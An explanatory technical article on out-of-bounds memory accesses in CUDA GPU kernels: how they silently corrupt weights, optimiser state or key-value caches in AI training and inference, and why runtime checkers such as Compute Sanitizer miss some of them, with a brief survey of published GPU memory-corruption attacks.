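# Static detection of out-of-bounds memory accesses in GPU kernels, and why it matters for AI training and inference

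## What is an out-of-bounds access in a GPU kernel?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that carries out thousands of small computations at once. GPUs do most of the arithmetic in AI training and in inference, which is running a trained model. Programmers write most of the code for NVIDIA's GPUs in CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++. A kernel is a function that runs on the GPU. Kernels read their inputs from arrays in the GPU's memory and write their results to other arrays, but CUDA does not check that each read or write lands inside the intended array. One that lands outside it is an out-of-bounds access. It may crash the job, or it may cause silent corruption, which means producing wrong values without an error message.

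Few people who train or use a model write kernels themselves. A researcher typically writes Python code with a framework such as PyTorch, whose operators (such as matrix multiplication and layer normalisation) each launch one or more kernels. Some of those kernels are part of PyTorch. Others come from libraries such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS, for matrix arithmetic, and cuDNN, for neural-network operations, or from specialised code for attention, the step in which a language model relates the words of a text to one another. Serving engines, the programs that answer users' requests with a trained model, call these libraries and add their own kernels. Many array sizes depend on the length of the user's prompt, so they change from one request to the next.

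### Host code, threads, blocks and the grid

A CUDA program starts on the CPU, the computer's general-purpose processor, and the code that runs there is called host code. The host code allocates memory on the GPU, copies the input data into it, launches the kernel and copies the results back. Launching a kernel starts many threads, each of which runs the kernel's code from top to bottom. According to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, the overview chapter of the CUDA guide, one launch often starts millions of threads.

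CUDA groups the threads into blocks, and all the blocks of one launch form the grid. Every block in a grid has the same number of threads, at most 1,024 on current GPUs. The threads of a block run together on one of the GPU's processing units, so they can exchange data and wait for one another. Threads in different blocks generally cannot, because the GPU may run the blocks in any order. The host code sets the number of blocks and the number of threads per block at launch, in triple angle brackets after the kernel's name. For example, `<<<4, 256>>>` launches a grid of 4 blocks with 256 threads each.

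All threads run the same code, and only their identifiers tell them apart. A thread can look up its own number within its block (`threadIdx`), the number of its block within the grid (`blockIdx`) and the number of threads per block (`blockDim`). Both kinds of number start at zero. From these a thread computes the position in the array on which it should work:

index = blockIdx × blockDim + threadIdx

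With blocks of 256 threads, thread 17 of block 3 gets the index 3 × 256 + 17 = 785, which no other thread in the grid shares. NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA C++* applies the formula to a kernel that adds arrays A and B and stores the sums in array C. The thread with index 785 reads A[785] and B[785] and writes C[785]. Blocks and grids can also have two or three dimensions, which is convenient for matrices, and the same arithmetic applies along each dimension.

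### Three memory spaces

An allocation is a contiguous piece of memory obtained in one request, with a starting address and a size. Kernels use allocations in three main memory spaces, and an access can go out of bounds in any of them.

Global memory is the GPU's large main memory. The host code usually allocates it, every thread in the grid can read and write it, and its contents persist from one kernel to the next. It holds a model's weights and the inputs and outputs of each kernel. Shared memory is on the chip and is much smaller and faster. Each block has its own portion, which lasts only as long as the kernel runs. Programmers use it as a workspace, for instance to load a piece of a matrix once so that all the threads in a block can reuse it.

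Local memory is private to a single thread. According to NVIDIA's *Writing SIMT Kernels* (SIMT, "single instruction, multiple threads", is CUDA's style of execution), "local" refers to which thread can see the data, which is stored in the same physical memory as global data. The compiler tends to put a thread's larger private arrays in local memory.

### What happens at the end of an array

A kernel typically receives only the address where an array starts in memory. It does not receive the array's length unless the programmer passes it as a separate argument. To read element *i* of an array of 4-byte numbers, a thread adds 4 × *i* to the starting address and reads whatever is stored there. Python raises an error when a program requests an element past the end of a list, because it compares the position with the length every time. CUDA, like C and C++, omits this check for performance, according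 to *Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs* (Ghosh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026).

An out-of-bounds access is undefined behaviour in C++, and therefore in CUDA. Under the definition in NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Guidelines for Robust and Safety Critical Programming* (2023), the language gives such an operation no meaning, and a program that executes one loses every guarantee about the rest of its behaviour. The programmer therefore cannot count on an error. The program may return the right answer for years and then a wrong one after a compiler update. Even computing an out-of-bounds address without using it is undefined. *Better Bug Detection*, an NVIDIA post for developers, reports cases in which a compiler dropped memory operations from a kernel because the programmer had built an address in an undefined way.

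Suppose that the three arrays of the adding kernel have 1,000 elements each and that the host code uses blocks of 256 threads. Three blocks provide only 768 threads, so the grid needs four. Host code usually calculates this number by adding 255 to the array length, dividing by 256 and dropping the remainder, which gives 4 here. Four blocks contain 1,024 threads, 24 more than each array has elements.

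| Block | Indices that its threads compute | Indices inside an array of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 255 | all |
| 1 | 256 to 511 | all |
| 2 | 512 to 767 | all |
| 3 | 768 to 1,023 | 768 to 999 |

Indices start at zero, so the last element of each array has index 999. Threads 232 to 255 of block 3 compute the indices 1,000 to 1,023. If nothing stops them, each of these 24 threads reads a number from beyond the end of A and another from beyond the end of B, then writes their sum beyond the end of C. With 4-byte numbers, the writes cover the 96 bytes that follow C in memory, which may well hold other data.

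The standard remedy is a guard, a test in the kernel that lets a thread access the arrays only if its index is smaller than their length. The 24 surplus threads then do nothing, which adds little running time. *CUDASecurity-ARR01*, a rule in the software company Qt's code checker, uses the same 1,000 elements and blocks of 256 in its example of correct code. In its example of incorrect code, the guard is missing and the host code launches eight blocks, or 2,048 threads. In CUDA's newer tile programming style, the programmer describes operations on whole pieces of an array and the compiler divides the work among threads. A load that overlaps the edge of an array can then fill the missing elements with zeros, and a store discards whatever falls outside. Kernels that need control over individual threads still depend on guards.

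Without a guard, the same kernel is correct for arrays of 1,024 elements, because the rounding formula again yields four blocks and each of the 1,024 threads has an element to work on. It is also correct for every other multiple of 256, but it accesses memory out of bounds for every length in between. An out-of-bounds access that occurs only for some inputs, such as certain array lengths or tensor shapes, is called input-dependent (a tensor is an array with any number of dimensions). Only one length in 256 is harmless, but the harmless lengths include 512, 1,024 and 4,096, the sort of numbers programmers pick for tests. NVIDIA's introduction first presents the adding kernel without a guard and with exactly 1,024 elements, then explains the assumption and adds the guard.

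A faulty guard can be just as hard to notice. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, 2026) gives an example kernel that checks whether the index is less than *or equal to* the length. With 1,000 elements, the thread with index 1,000 passes the check and accesses one element past the end. With 1,024 elements, no thread has index 1,024, so the mistake has no effect.

Ghosh and colleagues found the pattern outside textbook examples. In a fluid-simulation program, the host code always launches blocks of 16 × 16 threads, so the index reaches 255, but the user's settings determine the size of the array. When the two relevant settings are 1, the array has only 24 elements. In a graph-processing kernel, each thread reads the index from another array instead of computing it from thread identifiers. The program fills that array from the user's input graph, and neither the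 kernel nor the host code checks the index. A malformed graph can therefore make a thread access memory far outside the array it is indexing.

### Leaving the array but not the allocation

In the example so far, every array had its own allocation. Programs often divide one large allocation among several arrays instead. The part that belongs to one array or tensor is its logical extent, which may be much smaller than the allocation. An access that falls outside its array's logical extent but stays inside the same allocation is an intra-allocation out-of-bounds access.

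CUDA pushes programmers towards this arrangement in shared memory, because a kernel can have only one buffer there whose size is set at launch. A programmer who wants several arrays has to request one buffer large enough for all of them and work out by hand where each begins. NVIDIA illustrates this with three arrays, but two are enough to show the danger. Suppose a 512-byte buffer holds 128 integers of 2 bytes each, followed by 64 numbers of 4 bytes each, so that each array takes 256 bytes. Valid indices into the first array run from 0 to 127. A thread that writes to index 128 overwrites half of the first number in the second array. Any index from 128 to 255 lands in the second array, and the thread leaves the buffer only at 256. A check that compares addresses with the limits of the allocation misses all 128 of those bad indices.

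Something similar happens in local memory, for a different reason. A programmer may declare several separate private arrays, but the compiler merges them into a single allocation per thread, so the compiled program no longer contains the boundaries between them.

Machine-learning code produces the same situation in global memory through tensor views, which are tensors that refer to part of a larger block of data without copying it. *KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that adds a bias (a learned offset) to its input and, for speed, loads eight 2-byte numbers in a single operation. If the bias tensor is a view of one element, the first load reads that element and the seven numbers after it. Those seven may be ordinary numbers from another part of the allocation, and the kernel uses them in its computation.

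### Two ways of looking for the bug

A runtime checker watches memory accesses while the program runs, whereas static analysis examines the code without running it. NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer is the standard runtime checker for CUDA. In the unguarded adding kernel, a runtime checker finds no error when the test arrays have 1,024 elements, but a static analysis can treat the length as an unknown and check whether any value makes a thread access memory out of bounds.

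Either method can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is an alarm where there is no bug, and a false negative is a bug that raises no alarm. A static analysis is sound if it never declares an unsafe program safe under the analysis's stated assumptions. A tool that raised an alarm at every memory access would be sound but useless. The difficulty is to be sound with few false positives, and no general method avoids this problem entirely. Møller and Schwartzbach point out in *Static Program Analysis* that all interesting questions about what programs do are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly for every program, so automated reasoning generally has to approximate.

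Many static analyses use a solver for the final check. A solver is a program that finds values satisfying a set of constraints or shows that none exist. SAT solvers work with variables that are either true or false, and SMT solvers add theories such as integer arithmetic. For the adding kernel, the constraints are that the thread number is below 256, that the block number is below the rounded-up number of blocks, and that the resulting index is at least as large as the length. Length 1,000, block 3 and thread 232 satisfy all three, so the bug is real. The guard adds the constraint that the index is smaller than the length. This contradicts the constraint that the index is at least as large as the length, so no solution exists for any length.

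That result still depends on the host code passing a correct length. If it passes 1,024 for arrays of 1,000 elements, every thread satisfies the guard and the last 24 go out of bounds as before. The kernel's contract makes such assumptions explicit. It lists preconditions, which the caller must meet, and postconditions, which the kernel guarantees in return. Here a precondition would be that all three arrays have at least as many elements as the length argument specifies, and the safety proof holds only for host code that meets it.

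## What goes wrong in training or inference when a kernel leaves its buffer?

The outcome of an out-of-bounds access depends on what lies at the address the kernel computes. If no memory is mapped there, the GPU reports a fault and the program ends. Otherwise, the access produces no error message. A read returns whatever data is there, which may be the current values of another tensor or leftovers from an earlier kernel, and a write replaces that data. The access has no visible effect if it touches unused padding or if nothing later depends on the value.

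### Why a small overrun rarely causes a fault

Kernels use virtual addresses, which the GPU's memory management unit (MMU) translates into physical addresses using a table with an entry for each page, a fixed-size block of addresses. NVIDIA's *Pascal MMU Format Changes*, which covers the 2016 GPU generation, lists pages of 4 KB, 64 KB and 2 MB. Each entry has one bit that marks the page as valid and another that can make it read-only, but no information about arrays. The MMU can therefore block an access to a page without a valid entry, but it allows a read from any valid page, even if the read falls outside the array the programmer intended.

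The unguarded adding kernel writes to the 96 bytes after the 4,000-byte array C. If C begins at the start of a page, the last stray write ends at byte 4,096, exactly where a 4 KB page ends. With a 2 MB page, the kernel would have to go another two million bytes before it reached a page that might be invalid.

Memory also often comes in units far larger than the array. Programmers who build their own allocators with the functions described in NVIDIA's *Introducing Low-Level GPU Virtual Memory Management* must round each request up to a multiple of a fixed size. A user in the NVIDIA forum thread *Virtual memory management minimum granularity* measured that size as 2 MB on an RTX 3090.

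Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Securing GPU via Region-based Bounds Checking*. Their host code requested two arrays, A and B, of 16 four-byte integers each, in memory that the CPU and GPU share. CUDA placed the arrays 512 bytes apart, although each needed only 64 bytes. A single-threaded kernel then wrote to three out-of-bounds indices of A.

| Index written in A | Distance from the start of A | Result |
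|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 bytes | no side effect |
| 128 | 512 bytes | the write went through, at the address where B starts |
| 524,288 | 2 MB | the kernel aborted with an illegal memory access error |

The first write fell into the gap between the arrays. The second corrupted data, and the CPU could observe the corruption. From the third, Lee and colleagues conjectured that the GPU protects memory in units of 2 MB, which would match the largest page size in NVIDIA's list. Whether a write succeeds probably depends on more than how far it lands outside the buffer. Their small program had little else in memory, so the next page was probably invalid. In a training job that fills most of the GPU, the next page is usually in use, so the same write would probably succeed.

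### Why a fault surfaces late

When an access does hit an invalid page, the error does not reach the host code immediately, because kernel launches are asynchronous. The CPU puts each kernel in a queue and continues, so it may have launched dozens of others by the time the first one faults. The error then appears at some later call, often one that waits for the GPU, such as copying a result back. In Python, the error trace can point to a line unrelated to the faulty kernel. PyTorch includes a warning about this in its error message, with a suggestion to set `CUDA_LAUNCH_BLOCKING`, which makes the CPU wait after every launch. This slows execution, so developers use it only for debugging.

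The fault also affects the kernel's whole context, which holds the program's allocations and queued work on the GPU and is roughly the counterpart of a CPU process. After an illegal access, CUDA returns errors for all further work in that context, and the program has to restart. A training job loses its progress since the last checkpoint, the copy of its state that it periodically saves to disk. A serving engine loses the loaded model and every request it was working on.

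The driver, the system software that operates the GPU, records such events in the operating system's log under numbers called Xids. According to NVIDIA's *Xid Errors*, Xid 13 is a general application fault. It typically means that a program accessed memory past the end of an array, though an illegal instruction can also cause it. Xid 31 is a fault that the MMU reports, for example after an access to an illegal address. It usually comes from a bug in the application but sometimes from the driver or the hardware. Xids 43 and 45 often record the consequences of a fault. Xid 43 means that an application hit a fault and had to terminate while the GPU stayed healthy, and Xid 45 records the clean-up after an application has aborted.

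The messages seldom contain the detail a developer needs. An Xid 13 line on vineethac's blog (2026) ends in "Out Of Range Address" and identifies the processing unit involved, but lists the process as unknown. An Xid 31 line from a graphics job, in the 2022 forum thread *Nvidia XID error message*, gives the faulting address and shows that the access was a write. Neither message includes an array name or a line of source code. To find those, NVIDIA recommends rerunning the program under Compute Sanitizer or a debugger.

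NVIDIA's documents differ on whether to suspect the hardware or the application after an Xid error. *GPU Node Triage*, a guide for support teams, recommends hardware diagnostics first for Xid 13 and debugging the application only if they find nothing. It labels Xid 31 "Suspected Hardware Problems" and refers the reader to the vendor, whereas the Xid document describes it as typically an application bug. The current procedure for GPUs of the Ampere generation (2020) and later, in *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog*, is more careful. It tells operators to keep the complete message with the entries around it and to apply rules for combinations of Xids, so a single number is only a starting point. An out-of-bounds access to a valid page produces no Xid.

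### Memory pools put tensors side by side

Machine-learning frameworks make a silent outcome more likely because they pool GPU memory for speed. NVIDIA's post on virtual memory management explains that CUDA's ordinary function for releasing memory waits until the GPU has finished all pending work. A framework that used it to release thousands of tensors would leave the GPU idle much of the time. Frameworks instead obtain large allocations from CUDA, assign pieces of them to tensors, and reuse those pieces without involving CUDA.

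In PyTorch's source code, the caching allocator rounds each request up to a multiple of 512 bytes, and requests of up to 1 MB share allocations of 2 MB. TensorFlow by default takes nearly all the memory of every GPU visible to it, according to its GPU guide. JAX, Google's framework for numerical computing, reserves 75% of a GPU's memory when the first operation runs, according to its documentation. On a GPU with 80 GB, that is 60 GB in which a stray access will generally land on a valid page.

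The rounding can hide a bug for some array lengths and expose it for others. For an array of 1,000 elements, PyTorch rounds 4,000 bytes up to 4,096, so the adding kernel's 96 stray bytes exactly fill the padding and do no harm. An array of 1,025 elements needs 4,100 bytes and receives 4,608. The host code launches five blocks, or 1,280 threads, which write 5,120 bytes if the kernel has no guard. The first 127 stray numbers fall into the padding, and the other 128 overwrite the beginning of whatever comes next in the pool.

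The data next to a buffer depends on the order in which the program requested and released its tensors. During training, it may be the model's weights, their gradients (which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the error) or the optimiser state (running statistics from which the training algorithm calculates its updates). During inference, it may be the key-value cache, where a language model stores intermediate results for each token (unit of text) it has processed. Serving engines often manage this cache with their own allocator, and NVIDIA's *Virtual Memory Management* lists such caches among the uses of its low-level functions. If the neighbouring memory is free, an out-of-bounds write there does no harm. Memory pools also hide the boundaries between tensors from runtime checkers.

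Silent writes of this kind do occur in framework kernels. *GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generated unusual parameters for common operators and ran the operators under Compute Sanitizer. In PyTorch's adaptive average pooling, which averages a tensor down to a requested size, a flawed boundary check let the kernel write outside its buffer, and PyTorch reported no error. A transposed convolution, an operator that enlarges images, also wrote outside its buffer, but cuBLAS returned an error that the user could see. In TensorFlow, a convolution read outside its buffer with no error at the time, and the program crashed later. The paper's example pooling call requests an output 67,108,607 columns wide. Few models would make that call, and it gives little indication of how often a normal training job hits such a bug.

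### One bad write in training

Suppose the 128 stray numbers land during a training run. In each training step, the forward pass computes the model's output and its error, the backward pass computes the gradients, and the optimiser updates the weights.

If the numbers land in a gradient before the optimiser reads it, the optimiser makes 128 wrong updates. The next step replaces the gradient, but the changed weights remain. Many large jobs run copies of the model on several GPUs and average their gradients at every step, so a stray write on one GPU would reach the weights on all of them.

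If an out-of-bounds write changes the model's weights, every later forward pass uses the wrong values. Further training may gradually correct a small error. When several copies of the model are trained in parallel, PyTorch's DistributedDataParallel module exchanges gradients and assumes that the weights already match, so the copy with the wrong weights would stay different from the others.

Damage to the optimiser state can last surprisingly long. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight: *m*, of the gradient *g*, and *v*, of its square. With the usual settings, and leaving out two small corrections, each step computes:

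m = 0.9 × m + 0.1 × g

v = 0.999 × v + 0.001 × g²

weight = weight − learning rate × m / √v

An error in *m* shrinks by a tenth at every step, so it falls to 10% of its original size after 22 steps. An error in *v* takes about 2,300 steps to shrink as much, and the weight hardly moves while *v* is far too large. A negative number in *v* is worse because its square root is NaN ("not a number", the value that computers use for undefined results). The weight then becomes NaN too, as does nearly everything the model computes from it. Somebody notices at this point because the reported training error also becomes NaN.

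Checkpoints preserve the damage because they contain the weights and, for jobs that are meant to resume, the optimiser state. A job that restarts from a checkpoint saved after the bad write loads the wrong numbers again, so the operator has to return to an older one. The older checkpoint does not help for long if the same tensor shapes recur and the kernel repeats the stray write. This is likely, because a training loop requests its tensors in much the same order at every step.

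### One bad write in inference

An inference server loads the weights once and then only reads them, so a stray write to a weight persists until the server reloads the model, with no training steps to correct it. The corrupted weight affects every request whose computation uses it, possibly for weeks.

A wrong value in the key-value cache can affect every later token in the same response, and it lasts until the engine gives the space to another request and overwrites it. Some engines keep the cached results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them for other requests that begin the same way, so the error could reach other users. Most other tensors in inference are temporary, and later kernels overwrite them within a fraction of a second.

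An out-of-bounds read does not change stored data, but the kernel may use the out-of-bounds values in its result. In a server that handles many requests at once, those values could come from another user's request.

Only parts of these two paths rest on observation.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| A framework kernel writes outside its buffer and no error appears | Documented in PyTorch by Li and colleagues |
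| The write lands where a neighbouring array begins | Documented by Lee and colleagues for two small arrays; inferred for tensors in a pool |
| The neighbour holds weights, gradients, optimiser state or a key-value cache | Inferred from how pools work |
| A checkpoint preserves the wrong values | Inferred; the frameworks' documentation establishes what a checkpoint contains |
| Damage in inference lasts until a rewrite or a reload | Inferred from how servers use memory |
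| The model gives noticeably worse results | Inferred; it depends on which numbers change and by how much |

### Two documented cases of wrong output

Users have reported kernels that finished normally but returned nonsensical output. *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (Gao, Bi and colleagues, 2026) traces the causes of two such cases from the bug reports and fixes.

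The first concerns FlashInfer, a library of inference kernels. Its sampler chooses the next token of a response according to the probabilities the model computed. In the test script, only one token had a probability above zero, so the sampler should always have returned that token. Occasionally, it instead returned a large token ID outside the model's vocabulary.

The sampling kernel used FlagHeads, a routine from NVIDIA's CUB library that marks where each new run of values begins in a sequence. FlagHeads requires separate storage for its input and output, but the sampler passed the same variable for both. This aliasing, or use of two names for the same memory, made the behaviour undefined. Presumably some threads overwrote their inputs with results before other threads had read them. The maintainer could not reproduce the error at first because only the reporter's CUDA version selected an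 operation with this restriction. Using a separate output variable solved the problem.

The second case comes from xFormers, Meta's library of attention kernels. In attention, the model assigns each earlier token a score, and a function called softmax turns a row of scores into weights that add up to one. The kernel processes a long row in pieces and receives a bound, the number of valid columns still to come, so that it can ignore columns beyond the end. The code declared this bound as a signed 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. A larger number wraps around, so 40,000 becomes 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536, and every column appears to lie beyond the end. If the kernel leaves out all of them, softmax divides zero by zero, which gives NaN.

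Attention returned NaN for such long sequences, which could make an image-generation program produce a black picture. The fix changed the bound to a 32-bit integer, and the developers added tests with very long sequences.

Neither account establishes an out-of-bounds access. Gao and colleagues place the FlashInfer bug in a category that includes invalid bounds and pointers, but they attribute it to aliasing. In xFormers, the wrapped bound is always smaller than the true one, so the kernel skips valid elements and should not go past the end of the buffer. The cases are useful here because they show the symptom that silent corruption would produce. Someone who sees only an impossible token or a black picture cannot tell whether the cause was aliasing, a wrapped integer or a stray write.

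### Faulty hardware as a rival explanation

A defective GPU can also return wrong numbers or end a job with a memory error. According to NVIDIA's Xid document, a fault in the GPU's memory or in its connection to the computer could in theory cause almost any error. For Xid 13, the document marks all seven possible causes in its table, from application errors to overheating.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider's automatic checks had withdrawn from service. It made the computation deterministic, so any difference had to come from the hardware. Most of the gradient errors were small, but the models could still end up with different weights, and the training error sometimes jumped. Out-of-bounds writes that change a few numbers might have similar effects, although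 they can replace a number with one of any size. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) examined two and a half years of error records from Delta, a research cluster in Illinois. Memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on the newer H100 as on the A100, and GPU errors often made jobs fail.

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs protect their memory with an error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that reveal when stored data has changed by itself. ECC does not detect a kernel that writes to the wrong place or a processing unit that calculates a wrong result, because in both cases the GPU stores the wrong number with extra bits that match it. An ECC error in the log is good evidence of a hardware problem, but a clean log rules out neither faulty hardware nor an out-of-bounds write. NVIDIA's triage guide links Xid errors 48, 63, 64, 92, 94 and 95 to GPU memory errors, so an operator can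 look for these first.

The most informative test for telling a kernel bug from a hardware fault is to run the same job, with the same input and software, on a different GPU. The failure should recur if the kernel has a bug, but not if the original hardware is faulty. Failures that depend on the input also suggest a bug. If a job fails whenever a tensor has 1,025 elements but never when it has 1,024, a coding error is much more likely than a defective chip.

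Both tests can mislead. The FlashInfer bug looked like a problem with one user's machine until the maintainer compared software versions. An out-of-bounds write may also cause errors only intermittently on a healthy GPU, because the order of allocations affects what sits after the array in memory. For the hardware, NVIDIA's diagnostic suite for data-centre GPUs has a long version that takes about 30 minutes, and the company also has a more thorough field diagnostic. For the software, Compute Sanitizer reports the line of code that made an illegal access. Such a report is strong evidence of a software bug, but a run without reports doesn't rule one out.

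### Deliberate misuse

An attacker who controls some of a kernel's inputs can exploit the same bugs. The earliest well-known demonstration against machine learning is the Mind Control attack, which Park and colleagues published in 2021. According to Lee and colleagues, it used writes past the end of a buffer in the GPU kernels of deep-learning frameworks to run code of the attacker's choosing and lower the accuracy of the model's predictions. The attack works only if a kernel already has such a bug and the attacker has a way to trigger it.

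Citing earlier work, Li and colleagues explain that GPUs lack the protection, common on CPUs, that stops a program from writing to memory that holds executable instructions. A stray write can therefore change a kernel's instructions as well as its data. Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024) and Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert (2025) studied this kind of hijacking in more depth. Santos-Grueiro (2026) reports in *Gerrymandering the Warp* that they demonstrated memory corruption, code injection and the reuse of code already on the GPU. These attacks also start from a memory bug in the victim's kernel. Lee and colleagues similarly assume, for their proposed defence, that the attacker can submit malicious inputs, perhaps as another customer of the same cloud, but cannot alter the victim's program or the driver.

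Santos-Grueiro's own attack corrupts the data on which a group decision depends, without changing the code. Threads on a GPU can vote, for example to accept a batch of records only if every thread has approved its record. If an attacker changes the data that determine which threads count, a thread that would have voted no is left out and the vote passes. Santos-Grueiro built 102 test cases of this attack for NVIDIA GPUs, and the decision was wrong in every one. When the kernel checked the list of participants against a trusted source, all the decisions were correct. These were small test programs, so they don't show how many production systems are vulnerable.

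An attacker could reach the list of participants in three ways: through a field in a request that looks valid, through data that become outdated between a check and their use, or through a memory bug in a kernel. Proving that a kernel never leaves its buffers would rule out only the third.

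## Why do runtime checkers miss some of these bugs?

A runtime checker examines only the memory accesses that occur during the runs it monitors, and it compares each one with the boundaries it has recorded. It therefore misses a bug if no input in those runs triggers it. It can also miss an access that lands in a neighbouring allocation, where the address is valid, or one that leaves its own array but stays inside the same allocation. Newer checkers can catch most overruns into a neighbouring allocation, but only if the program requests each array from CUDA separately, which machine-learning frameworks usually don't do.

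### How Compute Sanitizer checks an access

Compute Sanitizer, part of the CUDA toolkit, contains four tools. The default, memcheck, checks for memory accesses that are out of bounds or misaligned (at an address that does not suit the size of the data). The other three check for conflicts between threads in shared memory, reads of uninitialised memory and misuse of synchronisation. A developer runs memcheck by typing `compute-sanitizer` before the program's name. The program needs no special compilation, according to NVIDIA's manual, *Compute Sanitizer*.

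Memcheck inserts extra instructions into the compiled kernel, a technique called binary instrumentation. NVIDIA compares the result to an assertion before every read and write that the address belongs to memory the program has allocated and not yet freed. If the address fails this test, memcheck reports the kernel, the thread and block, the address and the nearest allocation. It also reports the line of source code if the developer compiled the program with line information.

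Because memcheck works on compiled code, it can check libraries whose source the developer does not have. But compiled code is hard to analyse, so memcheck tests each access in isolation. It has no record of which array the programmer meant to access, so it accepts any address inside a live allocation.

### One bug in four runs

NVIDIA demonstrates the consequence with a small kernel called `scaleArray`, which multiplies each of the 512 numbers in an array by three. The host code launches one block of 1,024 threads, twice as many as necessary. The extra threads would be harmless if the kernel's bounds check were correct, but it tests whether the index is less than or equal to 512, so thread 512 accesses the element just past the end of the array.

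| Run | Allocations | How NVIDIA ran the program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the array only | normally | correct output, no error |
| 2 | the array only | under Compute Sanitizer | error reported for thread 512 |
| 3 | the array and a second buffer | under Compute Sanitizer | no errors |
| 4 | the array and a second buffer | recompiled with a new option, then under Compute Sanitizer | error reported for thread 512 |

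In the second run, memcheck reported an invalid 4-byte read just past the end of an allocation of 2,048 bytes, which is the size of the array. It stopped the kernel, so the array still contained its original values when the program printed them.

For the third run, NVIDIA added one line that allocates a second buffer, which the kernel never uses. CUDA happened to place this buffer directly after the array. Because of the same bug, thread 512 now read the first four bytes of the second buffer, tripled the value and wrote it back. Memcheck accepted both accesses because the address belonged to a live allocation. NVIDIA notes that the address sanitizers of GCC and Clang, the standard tools for finding such bugs in CPU programs, have the same weakness.

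### Fat pointers and padding

The option in the fourth run, `-fdevice-sanitize=memcheck`, arrived with CUDA 13.1. It makes the compiler insert the checks while building the kernel, when it can still trace where each address came from. The compiler turns ordinary pointers into fat pointers, which carry the current address along with the starting address and size of their allocation. Adding an offset to a fat pointer changes only the current address.

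In `scaleArray`, the fat pointer records the start of the array and a size of 2,048 bytes, so valid offsets run from 0 to 2,047. Thread 512 computes an offset of 4 × 512 = 2,048, so the check fails no matter what occupies that address. The error message lists the address as both out of bounds and inside the nearest allocation, the second buffer.

An older option, `--padding`, needs no recompilation. It extends every allocation with a strip of memory that the program may not touch. With 32 bytes of padding, memcheck would catch accesses to indices 512 through 519 of the array. An access much further out could land past the strip, in the next buffer. Padding is off by default because it can greatly increase memory use. It works for memory from CUDA's ordinary allocation functions. According to NVIDIA, it does not work for memory from the low-level virtual memory functions, which some serving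 engines use for their key-value caches. It also does not cover shared memory.

The compile-time option has no such gaps for an access to skip, but it has other limits. NVIDIA recommends it for debugging only. The checks need extra registers (the small, fast storage where a thread keeps the values it is working on), so some kernels exceed the available resources and fail to launch. The checks also add instructions that change the timing of threads, so a program with a hidden race, in which the result depends on the order in which threads run, may hang or crash under the option. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list several more restrictions.

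| Situation | What happens with the compile-time option |
|---|---|
| One module (a unit of GPU code that CUDA loads together) mixes functions compiled with and without the option | memcheck does not check the functions compiled without it |
| A program compiles kernels while it runs | the usual option has no effect on them, and the developer has to pass a different one |
| A kernel overruns one shared-memory array into another in the same allocation | memcheck misses the error |
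| Several blocks share their shared memory as a cluster | false positives |
| The GPU uses ordinary CPU memory through Heterogeneous Memory Management | false positives |

NVIDIA has since closed some gaps. According to a later edition of its *Release Notes*, version 2026.3 detects accesses beyond the boundaries of shared memory on Hopper-generation (2022) and newer GPUs.

For a module compiled entirely without the option, memcheck falls back on binary instrumentation. This matters for machine learning because NVIDIA distributes cuBLAS and cuDNN as compiled code. Developers can recompile their own kernels, but memcheck still uses the simpler check from the third run inside these libraries.

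### Three reasons for a miss

No version of the checker can catch a bug that the test never triggers, as when the unguarded adding kernel runs only on arrays of 1,024 elements. Chatterjee and colleagues found a layer-normalisation kernel that writes outside its shared memory at a batch size of 257, but the benchmark's shapes never triggered the bug.

The three reasons for a miss call for different remedies.

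| Reason | Binary instrumentation | With padding | With the compile-time option |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test run did not include an input that triggers the bug | misses it | misses it | misses it |
| The access landed in a neighbouring allocation | misses it | catches it if it falls in the padding | normally catches it |
| The access stayed inside one allocation | misses it | misses it | misses it |

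Fat pointers miss a stray access that stays inside one allocation because their bounds are those of the allocation. In the earlier example of the one-element bias view, all the stray reads stay within those bounds, so the checker does not flag them. To find the bug, a checker needs information about the view, which the Python code usually has but the compiled kernel does not.

### Memory pools remove the boundaries

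PyTorch's memory pool can place many tensors in one block, which CUDA treats as a single allocation. The compile-time option can catch an overrun into a neighbouring allocation, but not an overrun between tensors in the same block.

Suppose the array and the second buffer in `scaleArray` were PyTorch tensors. Each needs 2,048 bytes, a multiple of the 512 bytes to which PyTorch rounds, so they could sit side by side in one 2 MB allocation with no unused space between them. Thread 512 would again change the second tensor, but a fat pointer to the first would now have bounds 2 MB apart. If the first tensor started at the beginning of the allocation, the check would not fail until the kernel reached index 524,288. The compile-time option would therefore miss the bug that it caught in NVIDIA's fourth run. Padding would not help either, because it goes after the 2 MB allocation, not between the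 tensors.

PyTorch's developers ran into this problem while investigating a memory corruption bug. cuda-memcheck, the predecessor of Compute Sanitizer, did not find the bad accesses because many of them landed in valid pool memory, according to PyTorch's *Add env variable to bypass CUDACachingAllocator for debugging*. The developers added a setting, `PYTORCH_NO_CUDA_MEMORY_CACHING`, that makes PyTorch request each tensor from CUDA directly. When they tested it by deliberately introducing memory errors, cuda-memcheck reported an error where they expected one.

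The setting is still available, and PyTorch's *CUDA Environment Variables* recommends it for debugging. It works best with one of the other two remedies, because separately allocated tensors can still be adjacent in memory, as the array and buffer were in NVIDIA's third run. If the developer can recompile the kernel, the compile-time option should then catch the overrun. Padding gives partial protection for PyTorch's ready-made kernels and NVIDIA's libraries.

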